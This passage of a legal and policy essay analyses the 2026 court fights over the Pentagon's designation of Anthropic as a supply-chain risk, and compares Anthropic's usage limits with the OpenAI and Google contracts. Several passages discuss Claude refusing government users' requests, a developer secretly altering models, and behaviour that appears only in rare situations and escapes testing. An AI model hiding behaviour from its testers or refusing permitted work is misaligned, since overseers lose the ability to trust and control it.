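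She relied mostly on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the two bans had been in force for two years and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. During those years the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high-level clearance and praised its work. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing.

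The press coverage, the final refusal and the designation all fell within a few weeks, so the dates alone cannot show whether Hegseth was reacting to the criticism or to the refusal. His post and Michael's memo are better evidence, and they strongly suggest that the criticism mattered.

Lin also found that the memo was based on a misunderstanding of the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence that a model running on Pentagon systems does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government did not rebut this. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during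 operations. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

This mistake was partly why Lin found a breach of due process. If the Pentagon had told Anthropic about its concerns before acting, she wrote, the company could easily have corrected them. She also held that the procurement law did not allow Hegseth to order military contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic.

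In April Anthropic began offering selected organisations its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It is at least awkward for the government's case, though a government might use a supplier it distrusts for defensive work and still keep that supplier away from weapons.

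Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court ruling

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law.

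The majority gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended".

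The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority applied this definition to a supplier that openly trains its product to refuse some requests, though an ordinary reader might take it to mean spies and saboteurs. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

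The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and hear the supplier afterwards if national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but the department reaffirmed the designation in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

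Two of the majority's three reasons look weaker beside the California record. The refusal that the government's lawyers kept citing there happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

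The majority's argument is stronger for future models. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A tamper-proof model gives little assurance if the Pentagon has to replace it several times a year with new ones that Anthropic trains according to its own principles. The Pentagon can test every new model, but testers may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. This is true of every supplier's models, so the Pentagon still needed a reason to think that Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to hide something.

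Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had told the lawyers, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". Those remarks suggest that she saw bad intent as central to the risk Congress had in mind. The law's references to sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions support her view. But it also includes the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate" and covers "any person", not only an adversary.

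That difference in wording means each court could be right about its own statute. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile, because both were considering the same dispute. A government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to punish a critic, so the best explanation may be that Lin considered the social media posts and the attempted boycott together with the designation, while the appeals court reviewed only a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

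Some early predictions that the designation would fail were too confident. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called it "political theater" in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, but they were right about only one of the two laws.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California.

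A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk.

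The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

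Congress could settle part of the question first. By late July, a defence bill for the following year contained language that would bar the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the California hearing.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon argues that it is accountable under laws that Congress wrote and courts can enforce, so a software company should not be able to add its own conditions to an operation that complies with them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

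"Mass surveillance" also has no agreed boundary, which creates a practical problem. An analyst tracing a foreign spy's contacts might need to search the records of thousands of Americans, and the analyst's superiors might not know whether Anthropic would call this a breach, or have time to ask. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. If that is accurate, Anthropic probably meant it as a concession, since a ban with exceptions is looser than one without them, but it would also have given a company employee a say in a military decision.

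The problem also arises through contractors. If a defence company builds Claude into a tool for planning operations, the military inherits Anthropic's terms without having negotiated them. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of certain subcontracts as well as direct purchases.

Anthropic accepted part of the Pentagon's argument. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, it could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

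The accountability argument therefore justifies insisting on "any lawful use" and finding another supplier when one refuses, but it does not justify telling a defence contractor to stop using Claude in non-military work or ordering the health department to stop using it.

### Anthropic's case for its limits

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what Claude cannot yet do reliably. Language models sometimes make mistakes that their developers did not expect, and the risk is greater when a model acts with little human supervision. A person can catch an error in a document summary, but an error by a weapon that selects its own targets may kill someone before anyone notices. Crane manufacturers also state how much their cranes can lift, and this is not treated as a veto over construction.

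Amodei wrote in an email to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations.

This works well for autonomous weapons. It implies that Anthropic should relax the limit as Claude becomes more reliable, and that test results could in principle settle the disagreement. The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model itself and can better judge whether one is fit for combat. But its testers do not see how the model was trained, and its developer may know of weaknesses that tests would miss.

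The argument is less convincing for surveillance. Anthropic did say that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But its main objection was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A more capable model would add to that worry. An agency could, for example, buy location data, match it with social media posts and have a model write a file on every person at a protest. If each step is legal, a contract that permits all lawful uses also permits the combination.

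Anthropic was therefore making a political judgement about surveillance as well as a technical one. It acknowledged this when it told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The UN Guiding Principles support its position, because they ask companies to do more than obey national law. Nobody elected Anthropic, but it was only declining to supply the tool, not trying to stop the government from carrying out surveillance. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to a replacement.

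### The power to cut off service as a security risk

A supplier that can withdraw or change its product has power over whoever depends on it. This concern underlies the legal arguments, and it would remain even if every judge agreed that Anthropic had acted in good faith. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink shows how much damage that power can do in a war. Israel reportedly dealt with the problem in advance by having Google and Amazon promise not to suspend service under the Nimbus contract.

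How serious the worry is depends on what the supplier can do. Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude already running on Pentagon systems, so it had much less control than SpaceX has over Starlink. It could refuse to supply the next version, as any company can when a contract ends. It could also train the next version to refuse more requests, the power the appeals court took most seriously.

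The Pentagon can manage open refusals. If a new model declines to help plan a strike, testers can find this out by asking it to, and the Pentagon can keep the old model or buy a different one. A hidden change to the model would be far more dangerous. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic made or planned one, and Lin noted that the government had identified no "articulable basis" for believing that it had. The appeals court does not seem to require such evidence, because it treats openly built-in restrictions and doubt about how the model will perform as enough.

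The Pentagon could also have protected itself without a blacklist by buying from several suppliers, requiring long notice before any withdrawal, or securing a right to keep using a model it had already tested. Both laws require the government to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which ones the Pentagon had considered.

Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. One possible explanation is that the military had come to depend on Claude and needed time to replace it. But if the Pentagon had really expected Anthropic to interfere with operations, it would presumably have wanted Claude out of its most sensitive systems much sooner.

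### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It has published extracts and a description of the terms, but not the whole contract. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The agreement says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

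OpenAI also described several safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices in the field. OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and some employees with security clearances stay involved in the work. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

On paper, OpenAI's agreement resembles what Anthropic wanted, but its limit on weapons depends on rules that the government writes, whereas Anthropic's applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change should not weaken the limit. Even so, the weapons clause forbids little beyond what Pentagon policy already forbade. Its main value may be that it gives OpenAI a contractual right to object.

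In a staff memo leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His opinion needs some discounting, because OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost. Filters that OpenAI runs itself could do more than Anthropic's contract did, since Anthropic had no way to see or block a forbidden request on Pentagon systems.

If a supplier's ability to interfere with its models is a security risk, as the Pentagon argued, OpenAI seems to pose more of one than Anthropic did, because OpenAI runs the filters and keeps staff close to the work. Yet the Pentagon accepted those arrangements from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who sets the limits than about who controls the software.

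Google's terms are known only from press reports. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported text, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. As with Starlink's terms, it is doubtful whether this wording bans anything. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

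If the reports are accurate, Google kept less control over its models than OpenAI says it kept over its own. Google could perhaps complain that the Pentagon had used its models in a way that was not intended, but it would have trouble showing that this broke the contract.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In California, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. Hundreds of Google employees also signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly went ahead with the contract.

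In 2018 a similar protest had helped persuade Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse, a decision that risked losing the company some future defence business. By April 2026 Google's managers had also seen the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor for refusing the Pentagon's terms.
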